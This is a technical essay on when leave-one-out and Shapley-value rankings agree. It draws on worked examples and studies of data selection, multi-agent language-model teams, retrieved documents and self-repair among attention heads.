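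The misleading ranking depends on the Shapley weights as well as the value function. With the original value function, the leave-one-out scores in the example are −1/4 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so ranking by magnitude correctly puts x₁ first. Leave-one-out gives every irrelevant feature a score of zero, provided that "the same prediction" means exactly the same output. If a feature is irrelevant, the other features already guarantee the prediction, so averaging over its possible values changes nothing. Changing either the value function or the weights therefore stops an irrelevant feature from outranking a relevant one by magnitude. Leave-one-out can still tie the two at zero, because a relevant feature also scores zero when the other features guarantee the prediction without it.

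## When does either ranking find the best group to remove or keep?

Pruning a network, choosing training data and plotting a deletion curve (performance as components are removed in order of rank) all involve choosing a group of components. Leave-one-out ranks components by how much damage removing each one does, so it is guaranteed to find the single removal that does the most damage and the one that does the least. For two or more removals, neither ranking is guaranteed to find the most or least damaging group.

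In the variant of game w with w(ac) = 9, both rankings put a and c in the top two places. Removing a and c leaves b, which is worth 3, but removing b and c leaves a, which is worth 1. Neither ranking therefore identifies the most damaging pair to remove, and leave-one-out gives b a score of zero.

The two rankings can also be right at different points on the same deletion curve. In the example of Gourvès and colleagues, features 2 and 3 are redundant and the full set is worth 10.

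| Ranking | Value after one removal | Value after two removals |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (1, then 2 or 3) | 7 | 7 |
| Shapley (2 and 3, then 1) | 10 | 0 |

Removing the top component in the leave-one-out ranking does more damage than removing the top one in the Shapley ranking, but removing the top two in the Shapley ranking destroys the model. The Shapley ranking is therefore better by average curve height (5, against 7 for leave-one-out), while leave-one-out is better if only one component is removed.

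A fixed ranking also has to make nested choices, since its top two components always include its top one. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Task-Driven Data Quality Management*, prove that with three or more components no ranking method can pick the best group at every size for every value function. Their example has three training points:

| Coalition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 23 | 123 |
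|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 7 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The best single point is 1, but the best pair is {2, 3}. Points 1, 2 and 3 have Shapley values of 3.67, 3.17 and 3.17, and leave-one-out scores of 0, 1 and 1. The Shapley ranking finds the best single point but misses the best pair, while the leave-one-out ranking does the opposite.

The Shapley ranking can even pick the worst group. Wang, Zeng and colleagues prove that this can happen at any group size below n when there are at least four components, even if v is submodular. For example, suppose components 1 and 2 are each worth 7 alone, and components 3 and 4 are each worth 5. The pair {1, 2} is worth 8, and every other pair and every larger coalition is worth 9. The Shapley values are 2.5, 2.5, 2 and 2, so the ranking picks {1, 2}, the only pair worth less than 9. Leave-one-out ties all four components at zero, and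 choosing two at random avoids the worst pair five times out of six.

This result concerns how many groups are better than the chosen one, not how much better they are. The loss here is only 1 point out of 9, but redundant data can make it much larger. In a test with 15 training points, nine belonged to one class and six to the other, and the six were near-copies of just two points. The Shapley ranking put those six first, so a classifier trained on only its top six points or fewer had examples of just one class and did no better than a trivial classifier.

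### Comparing two groups from their scores

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the transformed sums discussed earlier, study how well the values of two groups, S₁ and S₂, can be compared using Shapley values alone. A test, which may be randomized, takes the Shapley value of every component and outputs whether S₁ is worth less than S₂. They measure a test by two rates. The first is its lowest chance of being right over all value functions for which S₁ is worth at least as much as S₂, and the second is its lowest chance over all those for which S₁ is worth less. Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for each. Their theorem states that the two rates never add up to more than 1, so no test can guarantee a better than 1/2 chance of being right in both cases.

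The proof adds to v a function whose Shapley values are all zero. For a set T of at least two components, let u_T be 1 for coalitions that contain exactly one member of T and 0 for all others. When the components arrive in random order, the first member of T adds 1, the second subtracts 1, and the rest change nothing. Every member is as likely to come first as second, so its Shapley value is zero. Adding any multiple of u_T to v therefore leaves the Shapley values unchanged. If u_T differs between S₁ and S₂, a large enough multiple with the right sign reverses the order of v(S₁) and v(S₂). Such a T exists for any two different groups, provided there are at least three components and neither group is empty or contains everything.

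The theorem describes the worst case over all conceivable value functions, including ones in which adding a component does enormous harm, so it doesn't imply that Shapley values pick the better group only half the time in practice. Monotonicity alone is enough for Shapley values to settle some comparisons. Under it, a component with a Shapley value of zero adds nothing to any coalition, so a group of such components can't be worth more than any other group.

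Wang and colleagues extend the result to the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out, but their statement omits an exception for leave-one-out. If both groups being compared lack just one component, the difference between the groups' values equals the difference between two leave-one-out scores, so a test based on those scores is always right. For every other comparison, leave-one-out scores place no constraint on the value of at least one of the groups.

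Their own example of two value functions with equal Shapley values falls under this exception:

| Coalition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 23 | 123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| v′ | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The components are three clients that contribute data to a shared model, and the validation set draws equally on three sources, A, B and C. Under v, each client holds data from a different source. Under v′, clients 1 and 2 both hold data from A and B, and client 3 holds data from C.

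| Score | Under v | Under v′ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Banzhaf | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Leave-one-out | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 0, 1/3 |

Clients 1 and 2 are as good a pair as any under v but the worst pair under v′. Their Shapley and Banzhaf values, and client 3's, are the same in both cases. The leave-one-out scores differ, and under v′ they correctly favor pairs that include client 3. But they also rank client 3 first when there is room for only one client, which is the wrong choice because its data alone are worth 1/3, while the data of either other client alone are worth 2/3.

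### When the top of a ranking is the best group

Wang and colleagues also prove that Shapley values select the best group under certain conditions. Suppose a dataset contains k clean examples and some bad ones, such as mislabelled examples, and replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers a training set's value. Then the k examples with the highest Shapley values form the best training set of size k.

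The proof has two steps. First, every clean example is at least as desirable as every bad one, so it has at least as high a Shapley value. Second, swapping the bad examples in any other set of size k for the missing clean ones, one at a time, turns it into the clean set without lowering the set's value at any step.

This result still holds when Shapley values tie. A clean and a bad example can have equal Shapley values only if all the sibling gaps between them are zero. The two are then interchangeable, so either can be ranked first.

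Only part of the result holds for leave-one-out. It never ranks a bad example above a clean one, but it can tie them even when they are not interchangeable. Suppose a classifier decides one validation example by a vote in which four clean training examples count +1 each and two mislabelled ones count −1 each, and it needs a positive total to be right. The full total is 2, and removing any one example leaves it positive, so all six leave-one-out scores are zero. If the tie is broken by choosing four examples at random, the choice includes both mislabelled ones two times in five, and the prediction is then wrong because the total is zero. The Shapley ranking always keeps the four clean examples, but leave-one-out is sure to do so only if it scores every clean example strictly higher than every bad one.

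Even for the Shapley value, the guarantee covers only groups of size k. If we add a useless fourth feature to the example of Gourvès and colleagues, the three useful features are the clean items, and the Shapley ranking correctly puts them first. But its top two are features 2 and 3, which are worth 7 together, while the best pair is worth 10. Leave-one-out puts feature 1 first and ties the other three at zero, so its second choice is random. Two times in three it gets a pair worth 10, and otherwise it pairs feature 1 with the useless feature and gets a pair worth 0.

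For transformed sums, v(S) = f(total weight of S), the Shapley ranking selects the best group at every size, because that group consists of the heaviest components and the Shapley value never ranks a lighter component above a heavier one. Ties are harmless for the same reason as before. Leave-one-out also selects the best group at every size if f is strictly increasing, but if f has flat stretches, it can give components of different weights the same score and miss the best group. In the earlier example of three components with a cap of 1, all the leave-one-out scores are zero, so the ranking finds the best single component only one time in three.

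In their 2024 experiments, Wang and colleagues trained logistic regression models on 200 examples from each of several datasets. They compared sets chosen by Shapley value with 50,000 random training sets of each size. On the original data, the Shapley sets were at best slightly better than the average random set and far worse than the best one. With a large share of the labels flipped, the Shapley sets came close to the best random set or beat it. This matches the theory, because flipped labels create the division into clean and bad examples that the first theorem assumes. Wang and colleagues judged the selected sets on the same validation data used to compute the Shapley values, so the results show how well the ranking maximises v rather than how well the models handle new data.

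### A guarantee from limited curvature

If v is monotone and submodular with curvature κ, the top k components under the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value or leave-one-out are together worth at least (1−κ)² times as much as the best group of size k. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*.

A short proof starts from the earlier bounds, which keep every marginal contribution of i, and so its score, between (1−κ) · v({i}) and v({i}). The value of any group therefore lies between (1−κ) times the sum of its members' values alone and that sum itself. Let T be the group with the top k scores and B the best group of size k. Then

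v(T) ≥ (1−κ) · Σ over T of v({i}) ≥ (1−κ) · Σ over T of scores

and, since T has the highest scores,

(1−κ) · Σ over T of scores ≥ (1−κ) · Σ over B of scores ≥ (1−κ)² · Σ over B of v({i}) ≥ (1−κ)² · v(B)

With κ = 0.3, either ranking keeps at least 49 percent of the best possible value. The bound is the same for both, so it gives no reason to prefer one. Ranking components by the value each has on its own takes much less computation and improves the guarantee to 1−κ, or 70 percent here, because it avoids converting values to scores and back.

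When κ = 1, the bound is zero. Chi and colleagues consider the bound most useful for explaining why rankings fail on redundant data, but a ranking can still pick a group with a high value when the bound is low. In the four-component example where the Shapley ranking picks the worst pair, κ is 1, and that pair still has eight ninths of the best pair's value.

Their redundancy experiment has a similar limitation. They made training examples more alike by averaging features within each class. Between no averaging and full averaging, mean accuracy fell from 0.738 to 0.595 for Shapley selection and from 0.720 to 0.590 for Banzhaf selection. This fall is consistent with the bound but may have other causes, because they did not compute κ and averaging features also changes how much any model can learn from the data.

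### Scoring each validation example separately

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, a May 2026 paper, examines when the sum of a group's Shapley values predicts the group's value. It calls a value function Shapley-informative at size m if some fixed function of that sum predicts, with high probability, the value of a random group of size m to within a small error. Additive functions meet this condition exactly, but validation accuracy generally does not, because groups with the same sum can have very different accuracies.

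Whether the model gets one particular validation example right is easier to predict. The paper assumes that each training example either never helps or never hurts with that validation example. On the Wind dataset, at most 0.16 percent of any training example's sampled contributions broke this assumption. If the assumption holds, groups that lead the model to get the validation example right have a higher sum of Shapley values on average than groups that lead it to get the example wrong, so a threshold on the sum can separate the two.

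The paper derives a bound on how often the threshold fails and reports about 0.4 percent for a case that selects 400 of 2,000 training examples, but its formula gives about 50 percent with the stated inputs. The proof also treats the choices of training examples as independent after fixing whether the prediction is right, but fixing that makes them dependent. The support for the threshold therefore comes from the measurements, which show a clear separation.

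The paper's selection method, NASH, computes a separate Shapley value for each pair of a training example and a validation example. This takes no extra training runs, because accuracy is already an average over validation examples. For each validation example, NASH adds up the Shapley values of the selected group and passes the sum through a curve that flattens as it rises, such as 1 − e^(−λx), where λ is a positive constant. It then totals the results across validation examples and builds the group one training example at a time, always adding the one that raises the total most. Without the curve, this procedure would reproduce the ordinary Shapley ranking.

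The three clients under v′ show how this works. Each source counts as one validation example.

| Client | Source A | Source B | Source C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The averages are the ordinary Shapley values, which tie. With λ = 1, client 1 or 2 alone has a total of 0.79 and client 3 has 0.63, so NASH can start with client 1. Adding client 2 would bring the total to 1.26, while adding client 3 brings it to 1.42, so client 3 comes next. This order gives the best group at every size. Separate leave-one-out scores would not help, because clients 1 and 2 mask each other on both A and B and so score zero on each.

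In the paper's main experiments, NASH beat random selection and ordinary Shapley selection at every group size. These experiments included logistic regression and fine-tuning two older language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B. They also confirmed the 2024 finding that ordinary Shapley selection can be no better than random on clean data and improves as label noise increases. NASH still beat it on noisy data. The greedy step is fast once the Shapley values are available, taking about 53 seconds to select 10,000 of 20,000 training examples with 5,000 validation examples. NASH also improved selection with other semivalues, but results were still poor for semivalues that, like leave-one-out, give most of their weight to large coalitions.

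### Re-ranking after each step

NASH improves on a fixed ranking because it re-ranks every remaining candidate after each choice, so a component's worth can change with the group. Chi and colleagues describe selecting by Shapley values as using a linear approximation to v, in which a component is worth the same whatever the group already contains.

The same idea works for removals. In the example of Gourvès and colleagues, the leave-one-out scores are 3, 0 and 0. A fixed ranking drops features 2 and 3 and keeps feature 1, which is worth nothing alone. If the scores are recomputed after feature 2 is removed, feature 3 scores 10 and feature 1 still scores 3. Feature 1 is then removed next, leaving feature 3, which is worth 7 alone. Re-ranked leave-one-out therefore keeps the best group at both sizes. Recomputing Shapley values would not improve the Shapley ranking here, because it removes feature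 1 first, and the remaining pair is worth less than 10.

To measure how much fixed rankings lose, Chi and colleagues computed the order with the highest average value over all group sizes. This requires dynamic programming over all 2ⁿ coalitions, so it is feasible only for small datasets. On eight datasets, the best of nine simpler methods fell short of this order by 8 to 24 percent. Among the nine, Shapley values or a variant did best on five datasets, random selection did best on one, and leave-one-out did best on none.

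For larger datasets, they propose a greedy method that treats a validation example as covered once the group contains a nearby training example with the same label. Each step adds the training example that covers the most new validation examples. With 500 selected examples, this method averaged 0.828 accuracy, compared with 0.820 for Shapley selection. In a version for language models, they selected 10,000 of 200,000 instructions to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 63.9 percent on benchmarks, compared with 62.8 percent for random selection. These gains are small, so re-ranking seems to matter most when the group is small relative to the amount of redundancy.

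Greedy addition has a better worst case than a fixed ranking when components are redundant. If v is monotone and submodular, greedy addition reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best value at every group size, even when κ = 1. However, it needs many more evaluations of v. Scoring 1,000 attention heads once by leave-one-out takes 1,001 evaluations, but removing 100 of them and re-ranking after each removal takes about 95,000.

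Re-ranking after each removal can still miss the most damaging group. In the three-feature model, leave-one-out removes feature 1 first, and removing either remaining feature then leaves the value at 7 or more. It therefore misses the more damaging pair, {2, 3}. Testing every pair would find it, but with 1,000 heads that would take 499,500 evaluations.

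## How well do the rankings agree in measured systems?

An exact comparison needs the value of every coalition, so the best measurements come from systems with few components. Lu and colleagues evaluated every coalition in teams of four to six language-model agents and compared the two rankings in each team. Comparisons for retrieved documents are less clean. Most of the evidence is indirect inside language models, where a ranking may cover a thousand attention heads.

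### Teams of four to six agents

Besides PlanCraft, the agent study used three benchmarks: WorkBench (office tasks such as scheduling and email), BrowseComp-Plus (research questions about a fixed collection of documents) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). Each team had four or five workers and ran in four communication structures:

- Independent: the workers do not communicate, and the system returns the first successful attempt.
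- Decentralized: the workers share their findings after each round.
- Centralized: an extra agent, the orchestrator, assigns subtasks and writes the final answer.
- Hybrid: the team has an orchestrator, and the workers also share findings with each other.

In the main experiments, every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and each coalition attempted the same 100 tasks three times.

Lu and colleagues intervened on agents in four ways. They deleted the agent (ablation), asked a language model to estimate the team's result without it (judged removal), ran it on a different model, GPT-OSS-120B (model replacement), or gave it an optimized prompt (prompt optimization). Each intervention defines its own value function, but both rankings in a comparison use the same value function, so they cannot disagree because of different removal rules. The table gives the Spearman correlation (rho) between leave-one-out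 and Shapley rankings, averaged over the communication structures.

| Benchmark | Ablation | Judged removal | Model replacement | Prompt optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| WorkBench | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

(One passage in the paper's appendix gives means of 0.70 for judged removal and 0.63 for model replacement. The individual correlations in the same appendix support the higher figures in the table, which match the main text.)

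These teams are so small that a single correlation means little. With five agents and no ties, swapping two adjacent agents in one ranking lowers rho from 1 to 0.9. Two unrelated rankings of four agents match perfectly by chance one time in 24.

Measurement error can also make the two rankings look alike if both scores come from the same runs. Suppose every coalition had the same true value, so that the rankings reflected only noise. The Shapley difference between two agents is the mean of n−1 average gaps, one for each number of other agents present. The leave-one-out gap is one of these, so an error in it pushes both rankings the same way. If the errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large, the correlation between the two differences is 1/√K, where K is the sum of 1/C(n−2, k) over k from 0 to n−2. For five agents, K = 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1 = 2.67, so the correlation is 0.61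 and the expected rho between the two rankings is about 0.5. Teams of four or six give almost the same result.

The averages of 0.54 and 0.56 for model replacement on WorkBench and PlanCraft are barely above this level. Noise does not explain everything, though, because when Lu and colleagues repeated the PlanCraft ablations, the order of the coalitions was similar from one run to the next (rho of 0.76 to 0.86).

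### Teams with an essential agent

Agreement under ablation was more stable in teams that could do little or nothing without a particular agent. That agent was the orchestrator in the centralized and hybrid teams, and on LiveCodeBench it was also the Coder, the only agent that could edit the program.

Such an agent raises the correlation partly because it tends to come first in both rankings, which has a large effect in a small team. If one of six agents comes first in both rankings and the other five are in unrelated orders, rho still averages 0.43.

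The second effect is on the order of the other agents. As shown earlier, an essential component shifts the Shapley comparison between them towards large coalitions. If five workers achieve nothing without their orchestrator, the average gaps between two of them with zero, one, two and three other workers present have 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the effective weight. If the orchestrator were always present, each would have 25 percent. The leave-one-out gap is the one with all three other workers present, so it has 40 percent of the weight instead of 25.

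Lu and colleagues tested this by recomputing the Shapley values with the essential agent always present. The correlation among the remaining agents fell by 0.113 on average. The direction fits the change in weights, but they report correlations rather than sibling gaps, so the link to particular gaps is an inference.

In the independent structure on LiveCodeBench, each agent has its own copy of the program and only the Coder can write one, so the other three agents cannot contribute anything. The rho of 1.00 for ablation in this team is therefore weak evidence that the two ways of averaging agree in general.

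### Two agents with the same role

WorkBench has the lowest average rho for ablation. Rho was 0.50 in the independent structure, 0.10 in the decentralized one, and 0.90 in the centralized one. The published average implies a rho of about 0.90 in the hybrid structure too, so agreement was low only in teams without an orchestrator.

Lu and colleagues attribute it to redundancy. Three of the workers specialise in calendars, project management and analytics. The other two are identical generalists that handle customer records and email, so each can cover for the other. In terms of sibling gaps, replacing a specialist with a generalist should help when the other generalist is missing and hurt when it is present.

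In the independent structure, a team succeeds if any worker does, which allows a rough calculation. Suppose each specialist solves a share s of the tasks, both generalists solve the same separate share c, and no task has any other solver. A specialist scores s by either method. A generalist has a Shapley value of c/2 and a leave-one-out score of 0, so the two methods rank specialists and generalists in opposite orders if c is greater than 2s. The generalists cover two domains and each specialist covers one. If the domains are equally difficult and have the same number of tasks, c equals 2s, all five Shapley values tie, and measurement error determines their order.

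The published entropy figures fit the Shapley part of this calculation but not the leave-one-out part. Normalised entropy is 1 if all agents' scores are equally large and 0 if one agent has all the credit. The independent WorkBench team's Shapley values had an entropy of 0.98, close to a five-way tie. If both generalists had leave-one-out scores of zero, the entropy of the team's leave-one-out scores would be at most log 3/log 5, or 0.68, but it was 0.94. The generalists' measured leave-one-out scores must therefore have been similar in size to some of the specialists' scores, probably because all five were small and noisy.

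When Lu and colleagues ran the WorkBench team on another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same two structures had the lowest correlations for ablation, 0.36 and 0.10. This time the researchers point to saturation, where the full team's success levels off and individual contributions become hard to distinguish. Redundancy and noise probably both play a part, but the correlations alone don't show how much each contributes.

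### Weak effects and simulated removals

Model replacement has the lowest average correlation of the four interventions. An agent with a new model keeps its role, so the team rarely breaks down. The median Shapley value was 1.2 percentage points in magnitude, compared with 2.6 for ablation. A leave-one-out score depends on a single comparison, so an error of 1.2 points, about one task in a hundred, would not be surprising.

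Under judged removal, where a judge model estimates the effect of removing agents, the two rankings can agree even when the estimated value function is wrong. For the independent BrowseComp-Plus team, leave-one-out and Shapley scores based on a judge's estimates ranked the agents identically. But all four judge models ranked the coalitions in largely the opposite order from real ablations, with rho between −0.72 and −0.77.

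The pattern for GPT-5.4 mostly held on three benchmarks when the agents ran on other models. The average correlations were 0.75 for ablation, 0.87 for judged removal, 0.57 for model replacement and 0.62 for prompt optimization. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value ranked the same agent first in 39 of 47 settings, often even when the rest of the order differed.

### Does the choice of ranking change the outcome?

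Lu and colleagues also used the rankings to choose the order in which to change agents, and measured success on 200 new tasks as they changed one after another. When the change was ablation, they removed the least useful agents first. They summarised each success curve by its average height (AUC), which was typically 0.38. Leave-one-out scored 0.004 lower than the Shapley value on average, and the largest difference in any setting was 0.040. With the other models, the average difference was 0.005.

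The AUC is not very sensitive to the order of the agents. Every ranking gives the same first and last points on the curve, because no agent has received the intervention at the first and every agent has at the last. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes only one point. In a team of five, a swap that reduces success at that point by 6 percentage points lowers the AUC by only 0.01. The first step of the curve is therefore more useful than the AUC to someone who plans to change a single agent.

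Matching the value function to the planned change affected results more than choosing between leave-one-out and the Shapley value. An earlier method uses Shapley values from ablation to choose which agent's prompt to optimize. When it chose one agent to optimize, teams succeeded on 44.2 percent of tasks. Choosing the agent by the measured effect of optimized prompts raised this to 48.0 percent with leave-one-out and 49.1 percent with the Shapley value. In a medical team, switching the metric from diagnostic accuracy to ethical reasoning almost completely reversed the leave-one-out ranking.

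Computing exact Shapley values took 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens as leave-one-out. The next table gives the total number of non-empty coalitions across the four structures and the token savings for two of the interventions.

| Benchmark | Coalitions, leave-one-out | Coalitions, Shapley | Saving, ablation | Saving, model replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 26 | 188 | 3.3 times | 8.9 times |
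| WorkBench | 26 | 188 | 3.3 times | 11.9 times |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 22 | 92 | 2.2 times | 5.3 times |
| LiveCodeBench | 22 | 92 | 2.2 times | 5.3 times |

In one ablation run on BrowseComp-Plus, leave-one-out cost $1,857 and Shapley values cost $4,165. Leave-one-out saves less than the number of coalitions suggests, probably because it tests only the largest teams, which use the most tokens. Under model replacement, by contrast, every agent keeps working in every coalition. For a team this small, exact Shapley values are affordable if the decision matters.

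Some existing experiments already contain the data for another comparison of the two rankings. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided an agent into four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They started with Llama 3 8B in every module, substituted the model under test in all 16 combinations of modules, and computed exact Shapley values from the success rates. The leave-one-out scores can be computed from just five of those 16 results.

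### Retrieved documents

Some search systems retrieve documents and then use a language model to answer a question from them. A ranking of those documents can decide which publisher gets credit. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, computed exact Shapley values for six documents per question, using 100 questions each from the HotpotQA and MuSiQue datasets and 95 from MS MARCO. For each of the 64 coalitions of documents, a language model answered the question using only the documents in that coalition, and a judge model scored the answer.

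They used these values to evaluate methods that need less computation. Their own method, MaxShapley, matched the exact ranking better than leave-one-out did on all three datasets. Kendall's tau-b between the MaxShapley and exact rankings was above 0.5 on HotpotQA and MuSiQue and lower on MS MARCO.

The result does not isolate the effect of averaging. The judge behind the exact Shapley values had a reference answer, so those values and the leave-one-out scores used different value functions. Patel and colleagues also set scores below 0.05 to zero in both rankings, which created ties among the less useful documents. The judge was another source of error, since its scores averaged 0.3 for one answer and 1.0 for another with the same meaning.

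MaxShapley's own value function would allow a cleaner test. It splits an answer into key points and scores a coalition on each point by its most supportive document. Suppose three documents support a point with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Their Shapley values are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.10, and their leave-one-out scores are 0.1, 0 and 0. On a single point, the higher-scoring document is at least as desirable as the other, so the two rankings can differ in ties but never reverse a pair. Adding up scores over several points can reverse a pair, as with the solvers that shared credit for problems.

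In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared both scores on the same value function, a small neural network that estimates how useful a set of sentences is for answering a question. They report that leave-one-out gives duplicated sentences scores near zero, while Shapley values avoid this failure. Their Shapley values are estimates, based by default on 50 random orders of about ten sentences. The comparison favours the Shapley value because they trained the network to give supporting sentences higher Shapley values than distracting ones, but did not train it to produce a correct leave-one-out order.

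Test sets built by masking can leave out the cases where the rankings are most likely to differ. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines a benchmark that masks one part of a document at a time to locate the evidence for an answer, then discards ambiguous cases. Among 145 single-page questions, the benchmark kept 37 percent of those whose evidence had a copy and 68 percent of those whose evidence did not. The 37 percent figure is rough because only 30 questions had a copy. Still, this filter would make leave-one-out ablation look more reliable than it is on ordinary documents.

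### Self-repair in language models

In language models, the main reason to expect disagreement is self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for an ablated one. Researchers first described it in 2022, when they found the backup heads in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) then showed that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might encourage a network to develop redundant components.

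In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested individual heads on ordinary text in several model families. They compared a head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, with the drop in that logit after ablation. Self-repair is the difference between the two, so if a head's direct effect is 0.5 but ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between heads and tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the direct effect, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

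If self-repair cancelled the same fraction of every head's direct effect, leave-one-out would rank the heads by direct effect. The fraction varies between heads, so the two orders can differ. But these experiments do not measure how well Shapley and leave-one-out rankings agree, because a direct effect is not a Shapley value. A head's Shapley value also depends on what the head contributes when the components that repair its loss are missing, and removing one head at a time cannot measure this.

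The same amount of self-repair can reverse the order of two heads between the leave-one-out and Shapley rankings or leave it unchanged, depending on how the repair is spread across other components. The first head has a direct effect of 0.5 and an ablation effect of 0.2. If any one of r other components can provide the whole repair, this head contributes 0.5 when it arrives before all of them, with probability 1/(r+1), and 0.2 otherwise. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.2 + 0.3/(r+1), or 0.35 with one such component and 0.23 with nine. A second head that always adds 0.3 ranks above it on leave-one-out in both cases, but by Shapley value only with nine. If each of the nine components instead provides one ninth of the repair, the first head's Shapley value is 0.35 again, and the order reverses.

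Repair can also come from components that are not backups. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when the three main heads that copy the recipient's name in GPT-2 small are ablated, two "negative" heads account for 39 percent of the repair. These heads normally suppress a name that earlier heads have copied, so they have less to suppress when the copying heads are gone.

Suppressors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a copying head adds 4 to the logit difference, a negative head subtracts 1.5 when the copying head is active, and a third head always adds 3. The copying head has a Shapley value of 3.25 and a leave-one-out score of 2.5, so it ranks above the third head by Shapley value and below it by leave-one-out score.

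Some self-repair happens without a change in any other head. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's size before the model computes the logits. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could explain 30 percent of the repair. They examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The factor shrank on 91 percent of these tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

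LayerNorm alone does not necessarily reverse the order of two heads. Suppose all the heads write in the direction that raises the correct logit, and the rest of the stream is fixed and perpendicular to that direction. The logit then rises with the heads' total output, although less and less steeply. Because the logit always increases with this sum, Shapley values and ablation both rank the heads by how much they write. Real heads write in many directions, so this is only a limiting case.

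### Heads, experts and layers

Studies of a model's internal parts often estimate only one of the two rankings. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) ranks 1,152 attention heads by coalition ablation. It runs 200 experiments that each switch off about 5 percent of the heads, leaving about 1,094, and then fits a linear model that assumes few heads matter. The Shapley value gives less than 3 percent of its weight to coalitions within 15 heads of that size, so this ranking cannot substitute for a Shapley ranking.

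Adamczewski and Park (2019), in *Neuron ranking*, proposed two shortcuts for ranking the filters of an image network by Shapley value. One uses random samples, and the other uses only small coalitions and so gives no weight to the leave-one-out comparison. They report that their Shapley ranking was very similar to one from trainable switches, but that is not a comparison with ablation.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) approximates Shapley values for attention heads using single heads and pairs of heads. Its value function is the entropy of the heads' attention patterns, not the model's performance. Differences between this ranking and an accuracy-based ablation ranking could come from the value function, the approximation, or the Shapley averaging over sets of heads.

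Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removes up to seven of the experts active for a token in one such model, OLMoE, starting with the one that has the highest routing weight. The table shows the average rise in prediction loss, in nats, for three of the six layers tested.

| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
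|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.061 | 0.214 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 0.080 | 0.354 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

The paper interprets the small rises in loss outside layer 15 as redundancy. That is plausible, but if the removed experts were copies of each other, the loss should jump once the last copy was gone, and no jump appears with up to seven removals. Either another part of the model compensates for the missing experts, or they matter little for these tokens. The two rankings are more likely to disagree if another part compensates, and telling the cases apart would require removing the suspected substitutes too. Even at layer 15, most of the damage is in a minority of tokens. With seven experts removed, the median rise is below 0.02, but the 95th percentile is 2.6.

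*SHAPE* (2026) approximates Shapley values to decide which experts to prune. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) estimates Shapley values for the experts of a 56-billion-parameter model. If a ranking based on these estimates disagreed with a leave-one-out ranking, the cause could be estimation error, interactions between experts, or both.

*Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates Shapley values for whole layers and also ablates layers one at a time. A few early layers have far higher Shapley values than the rest. In Llama 3 8B, these are the first attention layer and the first two feed-forward layers.

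If the model fails completely whenever one of these three layers is missing, the argument about essential agents applies to the remaining layers. Half of the effective Shapley weight then falls on coalitions that keep more than about 84 percent of the other layers, instead of more than 50 percent. Shapley and leave-one-out rankings of the other layers should then agree more often than they would without essential layers, though this depends on how completely the model fails. A correlation over all the layers would be a poor test of this prediction, because the three essential layers would come first in both rankings and raise the correlation by themselves.

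## How can agreement be checked without evaluating every coalition?

Whether the two rankings agree on a pair of components depends on only n−1 numbers, the average sibling gaps d_0 to d_(n−2). The first and last gaps take few evaluations to measure, and sampling random coalitions gives estimates of the rest. A check can therefore start by measuring those two gaps, then sample coalitions only for pairs that they don't settle.

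### The two ends

Measuring v for each component alone and for the full set without each component takes 2n evaluations, or 2,000 for 1,000 attention heads. For each pair of components, the difference between their scores alone is d_0, the gap with no other component present. The difference between their leave-one-out scores is d_(n−2), the gap with all the others present.

If these two gaps have opposite signs, coalition ablation must reverse the pair's order at some removal rate, and the Shapley order can match the ablation order at only one of the two ends. If the gaps have the same sign, agreement is guaranteed only when no interaction involves more than two components, because the Shapley value is then the mean of the component-alone and leave-one-out scores. In the earlier four-component example with average gaps of 1, −2.5 and 1, the gaps at both ends are positive, but the Shapley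 difference is −0.17.

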